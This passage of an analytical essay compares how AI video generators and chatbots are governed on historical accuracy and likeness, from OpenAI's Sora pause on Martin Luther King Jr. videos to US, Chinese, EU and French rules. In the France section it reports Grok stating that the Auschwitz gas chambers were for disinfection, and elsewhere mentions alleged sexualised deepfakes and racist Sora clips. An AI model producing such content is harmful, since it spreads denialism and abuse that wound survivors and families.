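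On 16 October OpenAI and King Inc., the company that manages King's estate, announced a pause on videos of him while OpenAI strengthened its "guardrails for historical figures". In a joint statement, they acknowledged "strong free speech interests" in depicting such figures but said that public figures and their families "should ultimately have control" of their likenesses. Other estates could ask for the same treatment, which was no longer limited to people who had died "recently". The pause applied only to new videos, and a week later UATL's *In the age of AI, MLK Jr. has a disturbing new life* (2025) found old ones still circulating on social media.

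OpenAI closed the Sora app and website on 26 April 2026 and scheduled developers' access to end on 24 September. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) had reported in March that OpenAI wanted the computing power and staff for other work. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* covers refunds and exports but does not mention the King pause or the opt-out.

The question may arise again if Sora returns. In October 2026 the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed a report that OpenAI was negotiating to pass Sora to a start-up that makes AI video for film-makers (*OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活*, 2026). The start-up's founders include the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg and Bill Peebles, who used to lead Sora. The companies had not settled the terms, and it is unclear whether a new operator would honour the promises OpenAI made to estates.

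### What an estate controls

The joint statement gave the final decision to whoever holds the rights in a dead person's likeness. This has advantages, because a degrading video hurts the family more than it hurts a stranger, and a company that follows the family's wishes doesn't have to judge thousands of clips for truth or taste. But this control protects dignity and property rather than accuracy.

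A standard of historical accuracy would not have helped much against the cruellest clips, because few viewers could have mistaken a clip of King making monkey noises for real footage from 1963. The clip was racist abuse. A general ban on such abuse would have covered it, and would also have covered the same abuse of people who have no estate.

The King estate's control over his words has not always led to more accurate depictions of him. According to UATL, the estate has sued over his copyrighted speeches and policed the use of his recorded voice. Ava DuVernay's film *Selma* (2014) depicts his campaign for voting rights, but another studio had licensed the film rights to his speeches, so DuVernay had to write substitutes. In 2018 the estate's licensing company approved a Super Bowl advertisement for Ram trucks that used a sermon on service from February 1968. In the same sermon, King had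 mocked advertisers for telling people which car to drive. The magazine *Current Affairs* made a parody that put those lines over the same pictures of trucks. The parody represented King's view of car advertisements more fairly than the licensed version did, but estate control favours the licensed version.

Heirs do not always agree. Bernice King made the public appeal, but King Inc. made the request to OpenAI. The estate had sued her in 2014 for possession of her father's Nobel medal and Bible.

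An opt-out does not help people who have nobody to exercise it. Rosenberg, in *Forgiveness Before Permission*, objects that it makes individuals and estates search the internet for misuse that OpenAI could have prevented. The A.V. Club's *You can't make "disrespectful" videos of Martin Luther King Jr. in Sora* quotes a Hollywood agency executive who found that OpenAI had no formal procedure for opting out and that attempts were "slow and cumbersome". A family without an agency's lawyers would probably have struggled more. Some people have no family left to ask, including many of the Holocaust victims whose names the Facebook pages used.

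An invented speech is not evidence, even when a careful family writes it. Stacey Wales made an AI video of her brother, Christopher Pelkey, for the sentencing of the man who killed him in Arizona. She told a Harvard audience that she avoided anything she wasn't absolutely sure he would say. The judge imposed ten and a half years, more than the prosecution had requested. O’Grady (2026), in *‘Digital resurrection’ leaves legal, moral questions to the living*, reports that an appeals court overturned the sentence in September 2026, calling the use of the video a "fundamental error". The classicist Kathleen Coleman pointed out at the same Harvard event that nobody is completely predictable, so a script can be wrong however well its author knew the person.

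### Three imagined King videos

In November 1962 King spoke in a school gymnasium in Rocky Mount, North Carolina, and used an early version of the "I have a dream" passage. An audio recording survives. A teacher who added AI-generated pictures to the recording could label the words and voice as documented, the look of the gymnasium as inferred from photographs, and King's gestures as invented.

In a second video, King dictates "I have a dream" to a smartphone, which offers to track his sleep. The joke is the anachronism, which remains visible wherever people share the clip.

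A third video, grainy and black and white, shows King in a hotel room telling a friend that he takes orders from the Communist Party. No evidence supports this claim. But the FBI bugged King's hotel rooms, partly to look for Communist influence, so viewers could easily believe the clip came from its files.

OpenAI's pause blocked all three, and its earlier rules for historical figures did not distinguish between them. An estate that chose case by case could do worse than either policy. It might block the Rocky Mount video to protect the licence fee for the tape, but approve a new speech in which King praises a sponsor.

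### The case for artistic licence

Parody has to use its target's likeness so that people recognise the target. It is also often deliberately disrespectful, so the target's family is poorly suited to decide which parodies the public may see.

Counterfactual fiction about King has a strong precedent in "Return of the King", a 2006 episode of the animated series *The Boondocks*. In it, King survives the 1968 shooting, wakes from a coma in 2000 and is appalled by what he finds. He finally berates a Black audience in language the real King never used in public. The episode's point was that Americans honour a harmless memory of King and would turn on him if he came back. The civil rights leader Al Sharpton demanded an apology for it, but it won a Peabody Award. An estate that allowed only respectful depictions could have stopped the episode.

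Political critics need the same freedom. Politicians of every party quote King, usually a few favourite lines, and a satirist might want him to answer them. Bernice King replied to such arguments that her father's image is not in the public domain, which is a point about ownership, and that he was not an elected official. The second point is weak, because Martin Luther King changed American law without holding office, and people must be able to argue about him as freely as about a president.

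The best replies concern the medium. *The Boondocks* is a cartoon, whereas Sora imitated camera footage. Fortune (2025) describes a popular type of Sora clip that copied doorbell-camera recordings, which people associate with unstaged events. Most satire doesn't need this realism. The smartphone joke would work as a drawing, and only the confession depends on looking like film.

The number of clips also matters. Sora had a million downloads in under five days, according to *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (Munshi, 2025), and users could make a clip in less than a minute. People can argue with whoever made a single offensive sketch, but not with the makers of thousands of anonymous clips, which together can make up much of what a child sees of King. Still, volume is a better reason to limit what a feed recommends than to ban a subject.

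Users also moved Sora videos to TikTok, Instagram, X and Facebook, where new viewers might not know which app had produced them. A film-maker can reduce the risk of misleading them by putting the clue, such as the smartphone, in the picture instead of in a caption. Together, these replies justify blocking realistic fakes that could pass for records, but not evident parody or a labelled reconstruction like the Rocky Mount video.

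### California's exemptions

California's law on such videos predates Sora 2. It took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. *Assembly Bill No. 1836* (California Legislature, 2024) requires anyone who makes or distributes a digital replica of a "deceased personality" in a film, video or sound recording to get the rights holders' consent. Anyone who doesn't owes them their actual losses or $10,000, whichever is greater. The statute defines a digital replica as a "highly realistic" computer-made representation of an identifiable person who did not perform as shown, which excludes a cartoon of King.

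Users need no consent for several purposes:

- news, public affairs and sports coverage;
- comment, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody;
- showing the person as themselves in a documentary, historical or biographical way, "including some degree of fictionalization";
- fleeting or incidental appearances;
- advertisements for any of these.

Makers lose the third exemption if they intend to pass the work off as a genuine recording of the person and succeed. An honest re-enactment can therefore be lawful even if its dialogue is inaccurate, and accurate dialogue doesn't necessarily make a fake newsreel lawful. The California test covers only one half of historical fidelity, which is honesty about what kind of evidence the viewer is seeing. This is sensible, because a court that also had to judge the accuracy of the content would have to rule on what King really thought.

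It is less certain whether the law exempts counterfactual drama. An earlier version of the bill, as described by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, exempted showing the person as themselves in any audiovisual work, but the final wording requires a documentary or a "historical or biographical" treatment. A realistic film in which King lives until 2000 might count as biography with some fiction in it, or as comment on modern America, but a judge could disagree.

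The statute is still part of property law. It covers only people whose name or likeness had commercial value when they died, or gained it through their death, and protection ends 70 years after death. King's would run until April 2038. Helena Waterman-de Jong, the Auschwitz victim whose portrait "90's History" replaced, would get no protection, and the rule on replicas does not apply to single still pictures anyway. The rights end if the person has not transferred them and leaves no spouse, children, grandchildren or parents. A viewer misled by the fake confession could not sue under this law.

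Under California's law, heirs also can't recover damages for anything that happens before they register their claim with the state. Lawyers could dispute whether that law covers King, since he lived in Georgia.

The US Constitution limits how much further a state can go. Munshi explains that the Supreme Court held in 2012 that speech does not lose First Amendment protection just because it is false, and that a federal judge recently struck down a California law on political deepfakes during elections. OpenAI is not the government, so the First Amendment probably did not prevent it from pausing videos of King, and the company can block truthful videos that a legislature could not ban.

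### Newer American laws

New York strengthened its law in December 2025. Commercial users of a dead person's name, voice or image now need prior consent from the heirs or executors, according to Debevoise's *New York Enacts Landmark AI & Right of Publicity Laws* (2025). For digital replicas, Debevoise describes a separate ban that covers performers, while Martens, in *Fashion and entertainment professionals take note*, describes the duty as covering "deceased personalities" in general. The difference matters for political figures, who are rarely performers. King is outside the law on either reading because, according to Skadden's *Two Newly Enacted New York Laws Will Regulate Certain AI-Generated Images* (2026), it covers only people domiciled in New York when they died.

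Congress has considered a national rule, the NO FAKES Act, which would create a federal right in a person's voice and likeness. Platforms would have to remove unlicensed deepfakes, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). McDermott (2026) reports in *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* that the committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026. The bill will lapse unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

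MultiState's *Digital Replica Legislation in 2026 Expands Right of Publicity* reports proposals in several states to extend estates' control of a person's likeness from the present 10 to 20 years after death to as many as 100. A 100-year term would protect Henry Ford's likeness until 2047. Without broad exemptions for criticism and history, his heirs could object to a realistic film about his antisemitism while licensing one about his cars.

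### Disclosure under Article 50

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires disclosure instead of consent, and its duties for people who publish deepfakes have applied since 2 August 2026. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. A "deployer", meaning a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, must clearly disclose that such content is artificial no later than the first time someone sees or hears it.

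The duty is lighter for an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work". The deployer must still disclose that the generated content exists, but in a way that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work". A cinema film could presumably do this in its opening titles, without keeping a label on screen throughout. Because the work must be "evidently" of this kind, a hoax whose maker later calls it satire should not qualify. A scene that is evidently fictional in a cinema may also stop being so when somebody posts a thirty-second clip of it.

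Applied to the three imagined videos, the rules give these results:

| Video | OpenAI's King pause | California's replica law | Article 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled Rocky Mount speech | Blocked | Lawful as history | Clear disclosure |
| King and the smartphone | Blocked | Lawful as parody | Light disclosure, or none if nobody could think it real |
| Communist confession | Blocked | Probably unlawful without consent | Clear disclosure, but no ban |

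The table is based on the assumption that Article 50 covers dead people. The Act refers to "existing persons" without specifying whether that includes King, though a fake of a recognisable place or event could be covered even if he is not. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A school or broadcaster would have to label the Rocky Mount video, but a private user who made the confession for fun would not have to label it. Most people who made King clips on Sora were probably doing so for personal purposes.

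Disclosure would not remove the confession's influence either. In Clark and Lewandowsky's bribery experiment, the deepfake still influenced viewers after a specific warning. That is a good reason for a video generator to refuse the hotel-room scene, whoever owns King's likeness, and to refuse the same scene about someone who left no heirs.

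## Governments that require accurate history: the United States, China and France

Unlike California's replica law and the EU's disclosure rules, some governments' rules require accurate history, or something that sounds like it. The United States sets conditions on the language models its agencies buy, China removes altered videos of classics and revolutionary heroes, and France prosecutes people who deny certain crimes.

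Such rules can protect facts or an approved account of the past. One way to tell which a rule protects is to ask whether someone could break it by saying something true or asking a reasonable question about the evidence.

### An order about pictures that covers text

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It requires federal agencies to buy only large language models developed according to two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

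The stated reason for the order is that Americans of all ages will learn from AI, and that social agendas built into a model can distort its answers. The order's leading example is Gemini's pictures of the pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, though it does not name Google. Another is a model that refused to produce images celebrating white people's achievements. Yet the order defines a large language model as one that generates "natural-language responses", so the main duty it imposes doesn't cover an image generator.

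Prompt rewriting may narrow the gap in practice. If an agency buys a chatbot that generates images, a language model could determine who appears at the signing of the Declaration of Independence by rewriting the user's prompt before the image is generated. A vendor could reply that this hidden prompt is not a response to the user.

Trump limited the order to government purchases and wrote that Washington should be "hesitant to regulate" how AI models work in the private market. This limit is the best argument for the order, because a customer who wants accurate answers may refuse to buy a product that doesn't give them, and the developer can still sell it to everyone else. But the federal government is the world's largest buyer of goods and services, which is why the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) calls the resulting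 guidance the government's most significant regulation of AI so far. A company that changes a model for the government may not want to maintain a separate version for the public.

The order is also less neutral about history than its first principle suggests. It defines bias to include both the suppression of facts about race and the "incorporation" of concepts such as systemic racism. Suppose a federal employee asks a chatbot why the US Senate of the 1800s had no Black women. An accurate answer has to describe the laws and violence that kept Black Americans and women out of politics. One official could praise that answer as historically accurate, while another could object that it incorporates the concept of systemic racism, and the order gives no rule for deciding between them.

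The requirement also does not apply to everything the government shows the public. It does not cover the invented lines in the Founders Museum's videos, because PragerU's donors paid for that exhibit and no agency bought a language model to make it.

### What the contracts require

The order gave the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies' spending and purchasing, 120 days to write guidance. The office issued memorandum M-26-04 three weeks late, on 11 December 2025. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells agencies to request four things from every vendor of a language model:

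- a policy on acceptable uses;
- a summary of the model, system or training data;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the two principles.

None of these is a measure of historical accuracy. For some uses, an agency can choose to ask for more, including the results of bias tests, product features that make a model cite its sources, and the hidden instructions on how to respond when information is incomplete or open to interpretation. The last two would help with history because they would show whether a model separates documented facts from guesses.

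The memorandum is less strict about image generators. Agencies should use it to "inform" the documents they request for such tools "where practicable". Crowell & Moring find this flexibility notable given the order's criticism of AI-generated pictures. The memorandum also exempts national security systems, free open-source models and AI that contractors use incidentally for their own administration. It expires after two years unless the office extends it.

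Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The Energy Department sent its contracting officers instructions on 8 May. The department's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) repeats the phrase "historical accuracy" in its definitions, but the attached contract clause does not. Under the clause, contractors promise a system "oriented toward generating factual, grounded, and accurate outputs with documented limitations". They guarantee that they used reasonable methods to achieve this, but not that every answer will be right.

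Suppose the department's chatbot keeps giving 1946 as the year of the first atomic test, which took place in July 1945. Enforcement would go roughly like this:

1. Users report the mistake, and the department notifies the contractor of repeated errors.
2. The contractor makes reasonable corrections at its own expense.
3. If the department finds a serious breach of the clause, it sends a written notice and sets a deadline for a corrective plan.
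4. If the contractor misses the deadline, the department can withhold payment, suspend the faulty function, record the failure for future bids or end the contract.

This procedure is sensible for a wrong date but much less useful for a dispute about causes, because the clause doesn't explain how the department would establish that an answer was wrong. For now, the instructions also leave out the management contracts under which companies and universities run the national laboratories.

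### How "historical" dropped out

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the government use, so its wording matters more than any single department's. Under its June 2026 draft, a model "must prioritize historical accuracy". NOTUS's *Tech Companies Are Rejecting Trump’s Proposed ‘Woke’ AI Ban* reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, called the proposal "infeasible" because language models work with probabilities and nobody can guarantee that their answers are factual.

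Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a right-wing think tank, did not believe the companies were confused. He asked whether an AI would give someone the same information as a textbook. This is a fair standard for the date of the atomic test, but textbooks differ on the causes of the American Revolution.

Civil liberties groups worried less about feasibility than about who would judge accuracy. In a joint comment with three other groups, the privacy organisation EPIC (2026) objected that the draft left "historical accuracy" undefined while letting the government test compliance with its own benchmarks. In comments to NOTUS, Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, asked whether the truth might be "determined by whoever is in power in that moment". A vendor judged non-compliant could lose the contract and have to pay for removing its system.

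The GSA then softened the text. The final clause requires contractors to use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). This version drops the word "historical" and the ban on embedding partisan judgements. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It applies to chatbots and other products in which a language model is a material feature, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A chatbot that also generates images would therefore probably be covered.

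The change from "must" to "reasonable efforts" matters more than the dropped adjective, since a false statement about 1776 is inaccurate either way. The government kept the right to run automated tests for truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and to suspend a model at any time. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) that she did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant and that different people could understand it very differently.

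The executive order still binds agencies, regardless of the GSA's wording. In a memorandum of 20 October, the Pentagon reminded purchasing staff that compliance is mandatory and gave them template contract language (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Military departments may adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase.

### Grok and the missing penalties

Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an inaccurate model were "pretty harsh". Grok, xAI's chatbot, was the obvious test case. In February 2026 a coalition argued in a letter published by Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, that Grok's behaviour contradicted the executive order and that agencies had to stop using it. The coalition complained, among other things, that Grok had repeated Holocaust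 deniers' arguments.

The administration did not act on the complaint. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026), an article by a member of that coalition for the legal site Lawfare, reports that agencies kept expanding their use of Grok, including on a Pentagon platform open to more than three million people. xAI had signed an 18-month contract in September 2025, charging each agency 42 cents. M-26-04 directs agencies to amend such contracts only "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before extending them, so this one could run on its old terms until about March 2027.

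Hickok also criticises the memorandum for letting vendors test their own models and for sending users' complaints to the vendor. The point about testing is convincing, because a company that wants a contract has little reason to publish its worst results. The point about complaints is only partly right, since agencies must also give their own staff a way to report violations. Members of the public who use a government chatbot have no such guarantee.

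Some language models can check historical facts. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, identified the artist of Yale's anonymous sketchbook by finding and comparing sources. Hickok therefore goes too far in arguing that language models have no mechanism for determining what is factual. A purchasing rule could reasonably require a vendor to show that its product checks history.

No agency is publicly known to have ended a contract because a model got history wrong. The best-known action against a supposedly "woke" vendor had a different cause. In February 2026, Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company asked the Pentagon not to use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance.

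### From buyer to regulator

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, argued in a draft policy statement that companies may be deceiving consumers, who expect accuracy, if they distort AI outputs for undisclosed ideological aims (FTC, 2026). The draft was open for comment until 31 July 2026. It concerns AI systems in general, not only those the government buys, so it could apply to the hidden diversity intervention that outsiders suspected in Gemini.

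Much of this is ordinary consumer law. If Google recommends an image model for tasks that need factual accuracy, buyers may reasonably complain when it draws the wrong people. But according to NOTUS, the FTC also wrote that developers abuse consumers' trust if they train a model to correct what they believe are "historical injustices" in its factual answers. Here the FTC is judging the developer's motive as well as the result. Yet training a model to include Black Philadelphians in a street scene of 1776 would make the scene more accurate, even if the developer did it to correct an injustice.

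Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, reply that the government may not make itself the "arbiter of truth". Their objection is stronger here than against the purchasing rules, because a company can avoid those by not selling to the Pentagon, but it can't opt out of consumer law.

### China's campaign against altered classics

On 1 January 2026 China's National Radio and Television Administration, which regulates broadcasting and online video, began a month-long campaign against videos that use AI to alter well-known television dramas. It covered altered dramas based on the four classic novels, historical and revolutionary stories, and heroic figures. By the official count, platforms removed more than 23,000 videos in the first month and nearly 29,000 by 31 March.

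These figures average about 740 removals a day in January and about 100 a day over the next two months. People may have stopped making the videos, or officials may have put less effort into finding them. Without knowing how many altered videos were online, nobody can tell how thorough the campaign was.

The regulator gave several grounds for removing videos, and not all of them concerned historical accuracy. One was that a video could confuse viewers about real historical periods. Another was that a video seriously departed from the spirit and characters of the original work. In a December 2024 notice, the regulator had already complained about clips in which the Monkey King rides a motorcycle. He is the hero of *Journey to the West*, a sixteenth-century novel full of demons and magic, so the motorcycle doesn't contradict any historical record. A rule against such clips protects the dignity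 of a classic, as a court might protect an author's work from mutilation.

A separate law protects revolutionary heroes in China. The Heroes and Martyrs Protection Law, in force since May 2018, forbids anyone to distort, defame or deny their deeds and spirit. Close relatives can sue, and if there are none or they choose not to, public prosecutors can. The law therefore protects people without heirs, who are unprotected in California. Since March 2021, seriously insulting heroes and martyrs has also been a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison.

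The law can protect facts. It also forbids glorifying wars of aggression, so prosecutors could use it against a fake video of a Nanjing massacre survivor praising the Japanese army. Relatives of a dead soldier have reason to object to a deepfake that mocks the soldier, much as Martin Luther King's daughter had reason to object to deepfakes of her father.

In an earlier case, the same kind of protection worked against historical research. According to the official story, five Communist soldiers jumped off a cliff on Langya Mountain in 1941 to avoid capture by the Japanese, and two survived. In 2013, the historian Hong Zhenkuai compared inconsistent accounts of the episode and asked, among other things, where the men had jumped and whether the survivors had slid down instead. The survivors' sons sued, and in 2016 a Beijing court ordered Hong to apologise publicly.

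Hong had questioned details of the story, as a careful maker of reconstructions would before showing the scene. Under the London Charter, the maker would publish the conflicting accounts, and an animator could then draw two versions of the fall. The court treated the story as part of the nation's shared memory and held that Hong's questions had damaged the men's honour. Under such a ruling, the safest choice for someone making an AI video is to repeat the official version without expressing doubt.

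### France and the Auschwitz gas chambers

In November 2025 Grok wrote in French on the social network X that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau had been designed for disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus, not for mass murder. Like many denialist claims, this one starts from a fact, that the SS used Zyklon B to fumigate clothes and barracks. But the SS also used it to murder about a million people at the camp. Grok later wrote that its answer was wrong. The Paris prosecutor's office added the post to an existing investigation of X.

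French police and the EU police agency Europol searched X's Paris office on 3 February 2026, and prosecutors summoned Elon Musk. Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026), relaying the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, lists other suspected offences, including boosting far-right extremist content and allowing the chatbot to make sexualised deepfakes of women and children. The search is therefore weak evidence that the case over the gas chambers is strong.

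France's Gayssot Act of 1990 made it a crime to contest the crimes against humanity defined for the Nuremberg trial. The maximum penalty is a year in prison and a fine of €45,000. Since 2017 the law has also covered gross denial or trivialisation of other genocides and crimes against humanity, provided a French or international court has convicted someone of them.

French courts still send people to prison for this offence. On 22 September 2026, a Paris court sentenced a man to eight months for denying that the Nazi camps had gas chambers, according to AFPBB News' *ガス室の存在を否定、ホロコースト否定論者に拘禁8月 仏* (2026). Grok is a harder case because no person chose the words, so prosecutors would have to show that the company or one of its managers was responsible for them. Prosecuting a user who reposted the answer as fact would be simpler.

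The Holocaust is exceptionally well documented, but some of the deniers' fiercest opponents disliked France's use of the law to protect that fact. Pierre Vidal-Naquet, a historian whose parents were murdered at Auschwitz, spent years refuting deniers in print but opposed the Gayssot Act, which bans Holocaust denial. In 2005 he and 18 other historians signed a petition arguing that neither parliament nor the courts should define historical truth. The law's defenders answer that denial is a form of antisemitic abuse aimed at survivors and their families, and that courts are only punishing the abuse.

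The two positions differ less when applied to AI than to people. Vidal-Naquet wanted to defeat deniers in open argument, which historians cannot do when a chatbot repeats the deniers' claims to thousands of users in private conversations.

### Who decides what is accurate

| | United States | China | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Prioritise historical accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty | Do not distort classics, revolutionary history or heroes | Do not deny Nazi crimes or certain others that courts have established |
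| Who must comply | Companies that sell language models to federal agencies | Platforms and the people who post on them | Anyone who makes public statements |
| Penalties | Correction, withheld payment, loss of the contract | Removal, civil liability, up to three years in prison | Up to a year in prison and a €45,000 fine |
| Who decides | The purchasing agency | The regulator, prosecutors and courts | Courts, relying on earlier convictions |

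France leaves decisions about historical accuracy to the courts, which are best equipped to explain them because they hear both sides and publish their reasons. The French law covers only crimes that a court has already examined, so it covers very little of the past. It does not cover the Holodomor, for example, because no French or international court has convicted anyone for that famine.

In 2012 France's Constitutional Council struck down a law against denying genocides that parliament had recognised, which in practice meant the Armenian genocide. Most genocide scholars regard that genocide as established, but the ruling left it without criminal protection to keep politicians from deciding which historical facts deserve it.

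American agencies can change their minds much more easily. An official can decide that a model fails, and the vendor may not learn how the government tested it. The next administration could use the same wording for the opposite complaint, for instance to suspend a model that plays down slavery. Vendors can at least object, as they did to the GSA's draft, and can sue the government over a cancelled contract.

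### A disputed death toll and a disputed motive

In June 2020 Chinese and Indian soldiers fought in the Galwan Valley, on their countries' disputed border. India reported 20 dead. China gave no figure until February 2021, when it announced that four of its soldiers had died. The blogger Qiu Ziming suggested that the real number was higher, and a court in Nanjing sentenced him to eight months in prison for defaming heroes and martyrs.

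A chatbot that followed the American order would give China's figure, explain that China had released it eight months late, and add that some people doubt it. The order's sentence on uncertainty requires roughly that answer. French law would not prohibit it, because a border clash is not a crime against humanity. In China, the same answer would be risky for the company regardless of the true number.

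The American rule seems less reliable when the dispute is about American history. Historians disagree about how much the wish to protect slavery motivated some of the colonists who wanted independence. A good answer would present the evidence on each side. But if a user asked only why the colonies broke away, one official could classify any mention of slavery as "unsolicited ideological content", and another could classify its omission as inaccurate. A vendor that wanted to keep its contract would probably give the answer the current administration preferred.

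In France, a chatbot may report that the tribunal for Rwanda did not convict Bagosora of conspiracy, but someone who used this to argue that no genocide took place could face prosecution.

### A labelled what-if

The American order does not apply to film-makers, so it would not stop one from using AI to show the Chinese Communists surrendering on the Long March, their retreat of 1934–35, in a film labelled throughout as fiction. An agency's chatbot could even help with the script, because the duty of truthfulness covers requests for factual information, not requests for stories. The Energy Department's clause likewise requires neutrality only when the user hasn't asked for a particular perspective.

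The label would not protect the film from removal in China. The country has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, but the broadcasting regulator's grounds for removal include departing from the spirit of revolutionary stories, which a counterfactual film does on purpose. The film would be at risk because of the alternative history it presents, even though viewers would not be misled about what happened.

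In France the film would be lawful with the light disclosure that the EU requires for evident fiction. A novel in which Germany wins the war would also be lawful, because a story doesn't assert that its events took place. But a fiction label doesn't always protect a work there either. French courts have held that people can deny the Holocaust by insinuation, including by asking a question or expressing a doubt. A video titled "What if the gas chambers were only for disinfection?" could therefore lead to a conviction even if the word "fiction" stayed on the screen throughout.
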